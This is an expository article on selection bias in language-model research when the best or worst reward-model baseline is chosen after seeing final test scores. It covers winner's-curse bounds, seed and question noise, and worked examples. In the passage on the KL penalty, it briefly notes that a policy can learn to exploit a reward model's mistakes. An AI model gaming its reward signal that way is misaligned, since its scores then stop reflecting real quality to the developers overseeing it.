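# Selection bias from choosing evaluation baselines after seeing final policy performance

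## What it means to call a reward model the best or the worst

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use those scores to train the language model further. Many reward models are free to download, but they disagree with one another, and it is hard to know beforehand which will produce the best language model. Researchers who propose a new training method therefore often compare it with "the best" reward model in some collection, and sometimes with "the worst" as well. These comparisons are biased when the researchers decide which is which only after training a language model with every candidate and reading the final test scores. Those scores depend partly on chance, so the top one probably reflects some good luck and the bottom one some bad luck. This error is a form of selection bias, defined here as the difference between the expected reported score of an option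 picked this way and the score that option would earn on average over endless repeats.

Researchers usually assemble a candidate pool of K reward models and train K copies of the same language model, each with a different reward model. Each copy is called a policy. The researchers then run every trained policy on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A policy's score is its final performance, and the researchers compare the new method's score with these scores. Any result used as the point of comparison is a baseline.

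Gundersen, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, call an experiment of this type a model comparison study. Its aim is to find which of a set of models does a task better, by a stated measure, after learning from the same experience. They list 41 design decisions that can lead such a study to a false conclusion, including the choice of baselines. A weak baseline can turn a loss for the new method into a win without changing the method's own score.

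Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *RLAR*. Their method uses language-model agents to find or write a suitable reward function for each query. As baselines, they trained policies with five fixed reward models, one of which was GPT-5 instructed to grade answers. They trained from each of two starting models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, translation and conversation.

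### How a reward model enters training

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. The usual recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also follow, fits a score r so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer the judge preferred:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

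Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are the answers. Once fitted, the reward model gives any new answer a single number, which developers can use in several ways.

In reinforcement learning the number is itself the reward. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the subject, writes the goal as

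$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the policy π for drifting from a reference model, usually the one it started from. Without some restraint like this, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only an ordering. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model's scores sort them into preferred and rejected, and training makes the preferred answer likelier and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen reference model. For a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the loss is

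$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The reward r has dropped out of the formula. It matters only through the labels w and l, so two reward models that rank all answers alike would yield the same DPO training pairs even if their scores were on quite different scales. In reinforcement learning those two could still train different policies.

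Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model's weights. The model generates n answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose, but warns that accuracy can play a different role under other methods. Calling a reward model "best" is therefore meaningless without saying what it is used for and with which starting model.

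Chance affects both training and testing. A training run shuffles its data and samples answers at random. A number called the seed fixes that randomness, so repeating the run with a new seed produces a somewhat different policy. A finished policy also samples its answers, so its score can change from one test to the next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that when the developers of the Olmo 3 models repeated each evaluation of reasoning models three times, without retraining, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.16 points on the steadiest benchmark to 1.48 on the noisiest. He advises teams to run several seeds of their best settings, since a model that will go into use can benefit from a lucky run. That is sound advice for producing one good model, but the luckiest run is a poor guide to how later runs will score, and so to how good the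 reward model generally is.

### Rules for naming the best

The rule that takes the least work is to choose the reward model that scores highest on a leaderboard. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used one, which tests reward models on prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Its successor by Malik and colleagues mostly tests whether the reward model can find the one correct answer among four, and averages the results over six domains. Neither benchmark involves a policy. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), a study of switching between reward models during training, chose its "Best RM" this way, taking the one with the highest overall RewardBench score from a pool of four. A user could have made the same choice before training began. Other rules also don't need the policy's test results. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025),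 a survey, recommends choosing by intended use, computing budget and annotation cost.

A second option is a validation set, meaning questions that the researchers set aside for making choices and do not use for the final report. They train a policy with each of the K reward models, score all K policies on the validation questions, and keep the one that scores highest. This requires K training runs and a way to score the policies that does not depend on the reward models being compared, such as correct answers or an independent judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, tracked its reward model's score on prompts outside the training set every five steps. Such scores are a useful check on a single run, but they cannot rank one reward model against another. As Lambert points out, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged,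 so a 7 from one reward model cannot be compared with a 5 from another.

The remaining rules use the final test. Researchers can average each policy's scores over all benchmarks and call the reward model behind the top policy the best, or they can name a separate best for each benchmark. Both rules pick the best in hindsight. Wu and Lu (2025), who also study switching between reward models in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, write that their method surpasses the "best-performing RM identified in hindsight". One of their four reward models produced the top policy on four of the five benchmarks, and a different one did so on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

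An invented example shows how much the choice of best or worst reward model can depend on the rule used. The leaderboard column gives each reward model's accuracy at recognising the better answer, and the other columns give the scores of the policy trained with that reward model.

| Reward model | Leaderboard | Validation average | Maths test | Chat test | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
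| A | 84 | 62 | 58 | 62 | 60 |
| B | 79 | 65 | 59 | 67 | 63 |
| C | 76 | 64 | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| D | 72 | 60 | 71 | 51 | 61 |

A ranks first on the leaderboard, B on the validation set, and C on the test average. D is best at maths and B at chat. Suppose a new method scores 65 on maths and 63 on chat, an average of 64. It beats A by 4 points and B by 1, but loses to C by 1 and to the per-benchmark winners, D and B, by 5 on average. An abstract could present any of these four results as a comparison with "the best reward model".

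Which reward model is the worst also depends on the rule used to choose it. D comes last on the leaderboard and on the validation set. A comes last on the test average, although another rule ranks it best. A has the lowest maths score and D has the lowest chat score. The new method's lead over the worst is 3 points by either of the rules set in advance, 4 by the test average, and 9.5 if the comparison uses the lowest score on each benchmark.

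That last oddity also occurs in published results. The reward model at the top of Malik and colleagues' published list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, was one of five that Feng and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, it gave the lowest average of the five, 29.25, compared with 45.85 for the GPT-5 judge. It
 came top on none of the benchmarks, while each of the other four came top on at least one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, a different reward model, built for translation, gave the lowest average.

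The test average also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Three of the five Qwen3-8B policies scored zero on GSM8K because they had learned to put every answer in the format that another mathematics benchmark required. Over all nine benchmarks, the GPT-5 judge leads the translation reward model by 10.7 points on average, but without GSM8K the lead is about 0.6. A researcher who chooses the benchmarks after seeing the scores is therefore also partly choosing which reward model counts as the best.

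### What each baseline can answer

A best reward model chosen in advance shows what a user could have had by following a sensible rule and training once. The validation rule shows nearly the same thing for a user who can pay for K training runs before committing to one policy. If the new method beats these baselines, such users have a reason to switch to it.

The best in hindsight answers another question, namely how much the pool had to give. Write μ(k,b) for the score that reward model k would earn on benchmark b on average over many seeds, and let k* be whatever reward model some advance rule picks. Then

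$$\operatorname*{mean}_b\,\mu(k^*,b)\;\le\;\max_k\,\operatorname*{mean}_b\,\mu(k,b)\;\le\;\operatorname*{mean}_b\,\max_k\,\mu(k,b)$$

The middle quantity is the upper limit for any rule that chooses a single reward model, and the right-hand quantity is the upper limit for choosing a single reward model for each benchmark. It is legitimate to report estimates of these limits. If a leaderboard pick is already close to the middle quantity, a better rule for choosing one reward model can improve on it only slightly. A method that mixes reward models within a run may exceed either limit, since it can train a policy that no single member of the pool would have produced.

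Such a ceiling is harmless if it is labelled as a ceiling. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) has an example from a related problem, choosing one proof from several. A language model wrote 16 candidate proofs for each of 29 problems, and human experts graded all 464. One baseline, labelled as the performance ceiling, takes the proof with the highest human grade for each problem, and another takes the mean grade over the candidates. The first clearly can't be used to select proofs in practice, because it needs the experts' grades.

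Choosing the best reward model in hindsight also requires knowing the test results in advance, but this is easier to overlook because the winner is an ordinary named model that anyone can download. In the invented example, a user without the test results had no reason to choose C, since the leaderboard pointed to A and the validation set to B. Saying that users could have trained with C and scored 65 assumes they knew something that only the test could show. The per-benchmark best assumes even more, because it combines scores from two different policies, one for maths and one for chat. A user who needs only a maths model might reasonably hope to find D with maths validation questions, but a user who must serve both kinds of request with one policy cannot get both D's 71 and B's 67.

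The worst reward model in hindsight shows how much performance a bad choice would lose, but that loss depends heavily on which reward models are in the pool. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some poor reward models as controls by flipping preference labels. Including one of those in a pool may make the loss much larger, though no sensible user would have picked it. For someone who chooses blindly, the mean over the pool is a fairer estimate, and Nguyen and colleagues report such a mean as the result to expect from a randomly picked reward model. In the invented table, the mean is 62.25 and the worst result is 60.

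All these limits concern the long-run averages μ(k,b), but researchers see only noisy scores, often from a single run. The highest of several such scores tends to lie above the true ceiling.

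## Why the best of several noisy scores is too high and the worst too low

Suppose researchers test each of the K policies once. The score of policy k is

$$X_k=\mu_k+Z_k,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z_k]=0$$

Here μ_k is reward model k's true score, its long-run average, and Z_k is the noise in this one result. Each score is right on average, so a researcher who chose one reward model before the runs could report its score without bias.

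The bias comes from choosing afterwards. Let k* be the reward model with the highest true score. The maximum of all K scores can't be lower than the score of k*, and it is higher whenever another reward model happens to overtake k*. Taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k X_k\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[X_{k^*}]\;=\;\max_k\mu_k$$

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, uses the same inequality to explain why updates to predictive models look better on the data used to select them than on new data. Reversing all the signs shows that the expected value of the minimum is at or below the smallest true score. Each inequality is strict unless the same reward model always scores highest, for the maximum, or lowest, for the minimum.

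The excess also has an upper bound. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) notes that the winner's true score can't exceed the best true score in the pool. The reported maximum therefore exceeds that best true score by at most the winner's own noise, which is at most the largest noise term in the pool. The average excess is between zero and E[max Z_k], and it equals E[max Z_k] when all the reward models are equally good.

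Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The usual reference in machine learning is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. According to Viakhirev and colleagues, Cawley and Talbot found that the bias could be about as large as the differences between learning algorithms that researchers were trying to measure.

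### How large the shift is

If the noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and the same standard deviation σ, the expected maximum of the noise is σ times a number m_K that depends only on the pool size K. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. For two independent standard normals, the expected average is 0 and the expected distance is 2/√π, so m₂ is 1/√π, or about 0.56. Larger pools need numerical integration.

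| Candidates K | Expected maximum m_K | Bound √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |

Many papers use the bound in the last column because it has a simple formula. For standard normal noise and any positive t,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k Z_k]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k e^{tZ_k}\Big]\;=\;K e^{t^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and setting t to √(2 ln K) gives the bound. It is a valid upper limit, but Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it approximates the shift well only for large K. For a pool of four, it overstates the shift by more than 60%.

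Noise in real scores may not be normally distributed. Viakhirev and colleagues proved that for independent noise with any distribution, the expected maximum is at most √((K−1)/(2K)) times the square root of the summed variances. With four candidates of equal variance, this bound is 1.22σ. The figure of 1.03σ for normal noise can therefore be too low, but not by much in a small pool.

### Four equally good reward models

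Suppose four reward models are equally good. Policies trained with any of them would average 74.0 over endless repeats, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Researchers train one policy with each model. All four policies score at or below 74.0 only one time in sixteen, so the top score nearly always includes some luck. The top score averages 74.0 + 1.03 × 0.8, or about 74.8, and the bottom score averages about 73.2. The results table would typically show a gap of 1.6 points between the best and worst scores, even though the reward models are equally good.

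If the researchers train five policies with each reward model and average the five scores before picking a winner, the standard deviation falls to 0.8/√5, or 0.36, and the shift falls to about 0.37. The reported best is about 74.4 and the worst about 73.6. Halving the shift requires four times as many seeds, which takes a lot of computation when each seed means another training run.

The bias depends heavily on whether the researchers average over seeds before picking the best score. If they instead report the best single run out of the twenty, its expected score is 74.0 + 1.87 × 0.8, or 75.5, and the extra seeds will have made the bias worse. A larger pool of reward models also increases the bias, but slowly. With one seed each, the expected best score is 75.1 for eight equally good reward models and 75.5 for twenty.

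### Measured differences between training runs

The 0.8 in this example is realistic. *SD-Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train search agents from a 3-billion-parameter language model. Over five seeds, the standard deviation of the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks was 0.8 points.

Other papers report figures above and below that. Three of them repeated training runs with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained models on mathematics, *QLPO* (2026) trained reasoning models to answer more briefly, and *PRIOR* (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images, from two starting points. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeated DPO training. The last column below multiplies each standard deviation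 by 1.03 to show how far the best score of four equally good candidates would shift with that much noise.

| Source | Training | Seeds | Score | Standard deviation | Shift for best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SD-Search* | Reinforcement learning, 3B | 5 | Average of 7 benchmarks | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | GRPO, 1.5B and 7B | 3 | Average of 6 benchmarks | 0.46 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.45 |
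| *QLPO* | GRPO, 3B and 7B | 3 | Average of 5 benchmarks | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.72 and 0.51 |
| *PRIOR* | GRPO, 7B, two starting points | 3 | All questions of 5 benchmarks pooled | 0.19 and 1.08 | 0.20 and 1.11 |
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO | 3 | Single benchmarks | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.51 |

Three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek. They ran the training three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, a standard deviation of 0.5 from three seeds has an interval of about 0.26 to 3.1.

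Kirouane and Petrocheilos used supervised fine-tuning for these runs, with no reward model, so their 4.4 is better read as a warning than as a typical value for reward-model experiments. Two of the three runs scored about the same and the third collapsed. Noise of that kind is lopsided, and it would lower the worst score picked in hindsight much more than it would raise the best.

Noise can also differ between candidates. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two seeds each for SimPO and KTO, two preference-training alternatives to DPO. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2, while the KTO runs scored 47.8 and 50.3. Two seeds are too few to establish that KTO is less stable. But if some candidates in a pool are noisier than others of equal quality, the noisier ones will tend to come out both best and worst more often than the others.

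All these experiments changed the seed but kept the source of the reward fixed. In *SD-Search* and *PRIOR*, the reward came from checking the final answer. A learned reward model could plausibly add more variation between seeds, because a policy may discover the model's mistakes in some runs but not in others.

### Which noise more questions or more seeds remove

Repeating the training on a fixed test doesn't capture the noise from the choice of test questions. In an example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if both models always give the same answers, another equally good set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each count has a standard deviation of about 5. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of reinforcement-learning runs, mentions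 a ranking from 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

This counts as noise if the claim is about mathematical ability, as most papers' claims are meant to be, but not if the claim is about these exact questions.

A lucky training seed produces a policy that really is better than those the reward model usually produces, and it may be better on many questions at once. A longer test would measure that policy more precisely, but only more training runs would show how well policies trained with that reward model typically perform.

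Finally, each graded answer involves chance. The policy samples its answers at random, and when another language model acts as judge, its verdict on the same answer can change. *SGDPO* (2025) sent identical answers to a GPT judge repeatedly and found fairly consistent results on the chat benchmark MT-Bench but notably higher variance on another, AlpacaEval 2. The noise on AlpacaEval 2 can be larger than the seed noise in most of the table above. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports standard errors from the official AlpacaEval 2 software of 1.32 points for a Llama-3 model trained with DPO and 1.19 for one trained with SimPO.

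| Source of error | Do more test questions reduce it? | Do more seeds reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test questions | Yes | No |
| Training seed | No | Yes |
| Random variation in answers and verdicts | Yes | Yes |
| A judge's constant preference, such as for long answers | No | No |

The last row is not noise in the sense of the model above. A judge that always favours long answers changes the true score μ_k itself, and repeating the experiment reproduces the error. For the other three, a rough formula for the variance of one reward model's score, averaged over N questions and S seeds, is

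$$\sigma^2\approx\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{NS}$$

where the three numerators measure variation between questions, between training runs and between single graded answers. If a team has only a few hundred questions, the first term sets a floor that no number of seeds can lower.

### Noise that all candidates share

Not all of this variance can distort the choice of a winner. If the test happens to contain unusually hard questions, every policy scores lower and the ranking stays much the same. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats the questions as a random effect common to all the models, and Hu and Tang split the error of each candidate into a shared part and an individual part. In the simplest version, any two scores have the same correlation ρ, and the noise is

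$$Z_k=C+E_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(C)=\rho\sigma^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(E_k)=(1-\rho)\sigma^2$$

C is the same for every candidate, and the E_k are independent of C and of one another. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the maximum, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k Z_k\big]=\mathbb{E}[C]+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k E_k\big]=m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

because C averages zero. The shift of the minimum shrinks by the same factor. A correlation of 0.75 halves both.

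A reader can estimate the factor σ√(1−ρ) from published comparisons. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, or 2σ²(1−ρ) here, so dividing the standard deviation of a typical pairwise difference by √2 gives the factor. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish the standard errors of such differences and the correlations between models' scores, which would make this estimate easy. Wang calculates this standard error for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. For two models with about 50% accuracy, it is about 6 points when one ignores that they answered the same problems, and about 4 when one compares them problem by problem. Averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 1 and 2 points.

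Viakhirev and colleagues measured how sharing questions affects the bias. They took eight ways of prompting one language model and picked the one with the best score on 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. When every candidate answered the same 64 questions, the winner's reported accuracy exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. When the questions were split into eight separate sets of eight, one set per candidate, the average excess was 18.87 points. Much of the difference arises because a score on eight questions is noisier than a score on 64, with a standard deviation 2.8 times as large. But the bias grew 6.1-fold, and losing the shared noise accounts for part of the rest. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured a bias far below the √(2 ln K) bound in automated machine learning and give shared test data as the main reason.

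Neither study retrained its candidates with new seeds. Each reward model has its own training run, so training noise is mostly not shared between candidates and nearly all of it can affect the choice. Suppose, in the four-model example, that the choice of questions adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.8 between candidates. The part that differs between candidates, and so can affect the choice, has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √0.2, or 0.67 points. Combined with the training noise of 0.8, this makes 1.04, and the best of four scores is about 1.07 points too high on average. Ignoring the correlation would give 1.75. Training each candidate with five seeds would lower the shift to 0.78, but even an unlimited number of seeds would leave 0.69, because some candidates would still do better on these particular questions than on others like them.

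There may be a partial exception when researchers give every candidate the same seed. *The Illusion of Diversity* compared its own algorithm with GRPO on three matched seeds. With the smaller model, the scores of the two algorithms had standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.46. If the runs had been independent, the gain would have had a standard deviation of about 0.76. The three gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.17. So most of the variation between seeds seems to have affected both algorithms alike, perhaps through the order of the training data. Three pairs are weak evidence, and the comparison involved two algorithms, not two reward models, but matching the seeds requires no extra runs.

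### When the reward models really differ

Equal candidates are the worst case for this bias. Take two reward models whose scores have independent noise of 0.8 each, and let the better one lead by a true gap δ. The difference between their scores has standard deviation s = 0.8√2, or 1.13. The expected excess of the higher score over the better model's true score is

$$s\,\varphi(\delta/s)-\delta\,\Phi(-\delta/s)$$

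where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The excess is 0.45 points when the gap is zero, 0.12 when it is one point and 0.02 when it is two.

The selection bias defined earlier, which compares the winner's score with its true score, is only the first term. It falls more slowly, from 0.45 to 0.31 to 0.09. The two quantities differ because the winner is sometimes not the best reward model, and its true score is then lower than the best one's. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves in a related setting that true differences between candidates can only reduce the bias.

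For a larger pool, Hu and Tang give a convenient formula. If the true scores are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation d, and the individual noise has standard deviation τ, the expected selection bias is

$$m_K\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{d^2+\tau^2}}$$

With four reward models and τ = 0.8, this gives 0.82 points when d is zero, 0.58 when d is also 0.8, and 0.31 when d is 2. The noise model was tested on a different problem, in which language models rewrote their own instructions and kept the rewrite that scored best. When each choice was based on 16 test items, the winner's real lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting, and the noise model predicted these fractions closely.

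Reward models in a pool can be nearly tied or differ by much more than noise. Malik and colleagues trained policies by proximal policy optimisation and found similarly good results for every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on their benchmark, which is close to the tied case. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from mismatched base models or training prompts. In contrast, ordinary seed noise explains little of the 16.6-point gap between two of Feng and colleagues' Qwen3-8B policies, so the reward model behind the lower score was probably a bad choice for that starting model and not just an unlucky one. The top two or three candidates in the same pool can still be close enough for luck to decide between them.

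### A separate winner for each benchmark

Researchers who pick a separate best reward model for each benchmark repeat the selection every time and lose the benefit of averaging. Suppose there are B benchmarks, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ_b. The noise in the average score has standard deviation σ_b/√B, so picking one overall winner from a tied pool shifts the result by m_Kσ_b/√B. Picking a winner on each benchmark and then averaging the winning scores shifts it by m_Kσ_b, which is √B times as much.

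In the four-model example with five benchmarks, noise of 0.8 in the average implies noise of 1.79 on each benchmark. The model with the best overall average would score about 74.8, as before. Picking the best model separately on each benchmark would give an average of about 75.8, and picking the worst would give about 72.2, although all four reward models have a true score of 74.0 on every benchmark.

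That calculation probably exaggerates the difference, since a lucky training run may do well on several benchmarks at once. For the noisier of its two starting points, *PRIOR* reports standard deviations between 0.75 and 3.36 on single benchmarks, with a mean of 1.56, against 1.08 for all questions pooled. With that noise, the separate picks would be about 1.4 times as biased as the single pick, compared with about 2.2 times if the benchmarks were independent. Small benchmarks contribute most of the bias. In *SD-Search*, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 on one with 125, so winning on the small test is the weakest evidence about the reward model behind the result. The most extreme form of this repeated selection is picking the best result separately for each question.

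## Which side of the comparison the choice favours

When researchers pick a baseline in hindsight, luck in its score can bias the comparison for or against a new method. Comparing the method with the reward model that turned out best makes it look worse than it is, while comparing it with the one that turned out worst exaggerates its gain. Researchers also bias the comparison in the new method's favour if they train several versions of it and report the one with the highest test score, because that score is partly luck.

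In the earlier example, four equally good reward models had an average of 74.0 points and a standard deviation of 0.8. Suppose a new method also averages 74.0, so its true gain is zero, and all its versions are equally good. The last column of the table shows the gain that researchers would report on average.

| What the researchers compare | Which score shifts | New method's gain looks | Average reported gain |
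|---|---|---|---|
| One version of the method and one reward model, both named in advance | Neither | Right on average | 0.0 |
| One version, best reward model in hindsight | Baseline too high | Too small | −0.8 |
| One version, worst reward model in hindsight | Baseline too low | Too large | +0.8 |
| Best of 4 versions, reward model named in advance | Method too high | Too large | +0.8 |
| Best of 4 versions, best of 4 reward models | Both too high | Right on average | 0.0 |
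| Best of 20 versions, best of 4 reward models | Both too high, the method more so | Too large | +0.7 |
| One version, a weak reward model presented as the best | Neither | Too large | The true gap between the weak reward model and the best one |

Using the reward model that did best in hindsight as the baseline makes it harder for a team to show that its method is better, and easier for a critic to show that the method is no better than a single reward model.

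*Online Foundation Model Selection in Robotics* (2024) tested an algorithm that learns which of several models to use for each input, and compared it with the "best and worst single models", identified by average performance on the testing sets. Selecting the baselines this way probably makes the gain over the worst model somewhat too large and the gain over the best somewhat too small.

### Weak baselines presented as the best

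In the last row of the table, the mistake is calling a weak reward model the best. This mistake does not depend on luck. It can happen even when the model's score is perfectly accurate, so more seeds would not help. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, a new method that scored 40 would have beaten the RewardBench 2 leaderboard's first choice by almost 11 points but lost to the GPT-5 judge by almost 6. The win would be a fair comparison with a leaderboard pick, but not evidence that the method beats the best of the pool.

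A related problem arises when researchers choose a good baseline but run it badly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. They saw no improvement, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the models before training than other sources had. Such an error can be much larger than the effects of chance. In a test of software that speeds up computing code, *AutoTuneBench* (2026) found that the best program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search had improved on.

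Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, measured how common the problem is in a different field, machine learning on data arranged as networks. He used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value that another paper had already published for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published value would have closed at least half the gap between the method and the best result on that dataset.

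These percentages probably overstate the neglect. Ritzert's reference value is the highest result any earlier paper had published, so it was itself selected in hindsight and includes some luck. He also did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and he warns that the leaderboard may combine results from incompatible tests.

### Reporting the new method's best checkpoint

During training, researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and can test each one. They can also select among the new method's results by reporting the checkpoint with the best test score. *SPG* (2025), which proposes a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, reports the best checkpoint for every method in its main results and calls this a widely used protocol. Applying the same rule to every method removes much of the advantage, although a method with noisier checkpoint scores would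 still gain more from the rule.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared each method's best checkpoint with its checkpoint at a fixed point in training, in reinforcement learning for reasoning. The best checkpoint scored higher by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. Because these gains were similar, the new methods kept their main lead in mathematics, but several differences of less than a point reversed. Using the best checkpoint for the new methods alone would have increased their apparent advantage by an average of 1.71 points.

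Some of that boost may be real, because a policy can get worse late in training, which leaves an earlier checkpoint better than the final one. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied this in models trained on worked examples of mathematics. It could not establish that the selected checkpoints beat the final one on independent questions, and it found that scoring them on the questions used to select them could overstate the gain.

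### How often a method with no advantage comes first

Because the best reward model in hindsight has an inflated score, beating it may seem to be strong evidence. A simple calculation gives the probability that a method with no advantage would do so anyway. Suppose the new method and K reward models are equally good, and each gets one run. Every one of the K+1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so

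$$P(\text{new method comes first})=\frac{1}{K+1}$$

With four reward models, this is 20%. If the researchers try J equally good versions of the new method and report the best, J of the J+K scores belong to the new method, and the probability is

$$P(\text{some version of the new method comes first})=\frac{J}{J+K}$$

It is 50% with four versions against four reward models, and 80% with sixteen versions. These results hold whenever ties are negligible and the candidates are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them would not change the joint distribution of the scores. The noise does not have to be normal, and the scores do not have to be independent.

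Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ran a simulation that closely fits this calculation. They study researchers who try many prompts for a language model and report the best. Their two simulated systems had equally good prompts and answered the same 500 test questions. System B always had three prompts to choose from, while system A had between three and fifty.

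| Prompts for A (J) | Prompts for B (K) | A wins in the simulation | J/(J+K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 3 | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| 50 | 3 | 94.0% | 94.3% |

Each simulated figure comes from 2,000 trials, so the small differences from the formula are within the range of chance.

The formula fails when the versions of one system share luck that the other system's versions don't. In a second simulation, each system answered its own set of questions, so an easy set helped all of that system's prompts at once. With 20 prompts against 5, the system with more prompts won 70.7% of the time, compared with 80% by the formula. Checkpoints from a single training run also share much of their luck, so twenty checkpoints would give a smaller advantage than twenty separate runs.

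In the four-model example, a new method with no advantage scores 0.8 points below the best reward model on average. It still beats all four in one study out of five, by an average of about 0.5 points. A single half-point win over the best reward model in hindsight is therefore weak evidence that a new method has an advantage. The pool would need at least 19 equally good reward models to reduce the probability that a method with no advantage beats them all to 5%.

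The 20% is also the lowest chance of coming first for a new method that is exactly as good as the best reward model. If the other reward models are worse, they are less likely to beat it, and its chance rises above 20%. If the other three are far behind, the contest is effectively between two equal candidates, and the chance is 50%. Adding poor reward models to the pool therefore makes the list of defeated baselines longer without making the win more convincing.

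Repeating the whole experiment helps more. If the researchers retrain all five policies with new seeds and test them on new questions, a method with no advantage over four equal reward models would have only a 4% chance of coming first both times. Reusing the old questions would raise that chance, because a method that happened to suit them the first time would keep that advantage.

### An AutoML system that selected on its test data

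Zhang and Zhao found a one-sided selection in their own work on Orcetra, an automated machine learning (AutoML) program they wrote that tries many models on a dataset and returns the best one. Orcetra scored each candidate on the test data and reported the highest score. Its two rivals, FLAML and AutoGluon, chose their models with the training data and used the test data only once.

Zhang and Zhao compared the three programs on 513 datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, with ties on the rest. A sign test of Orcetra against FLAML gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵. Such a test shows that one program wins consistently, but not whether it wins because it is better or because the same bias recurs on every dataset.

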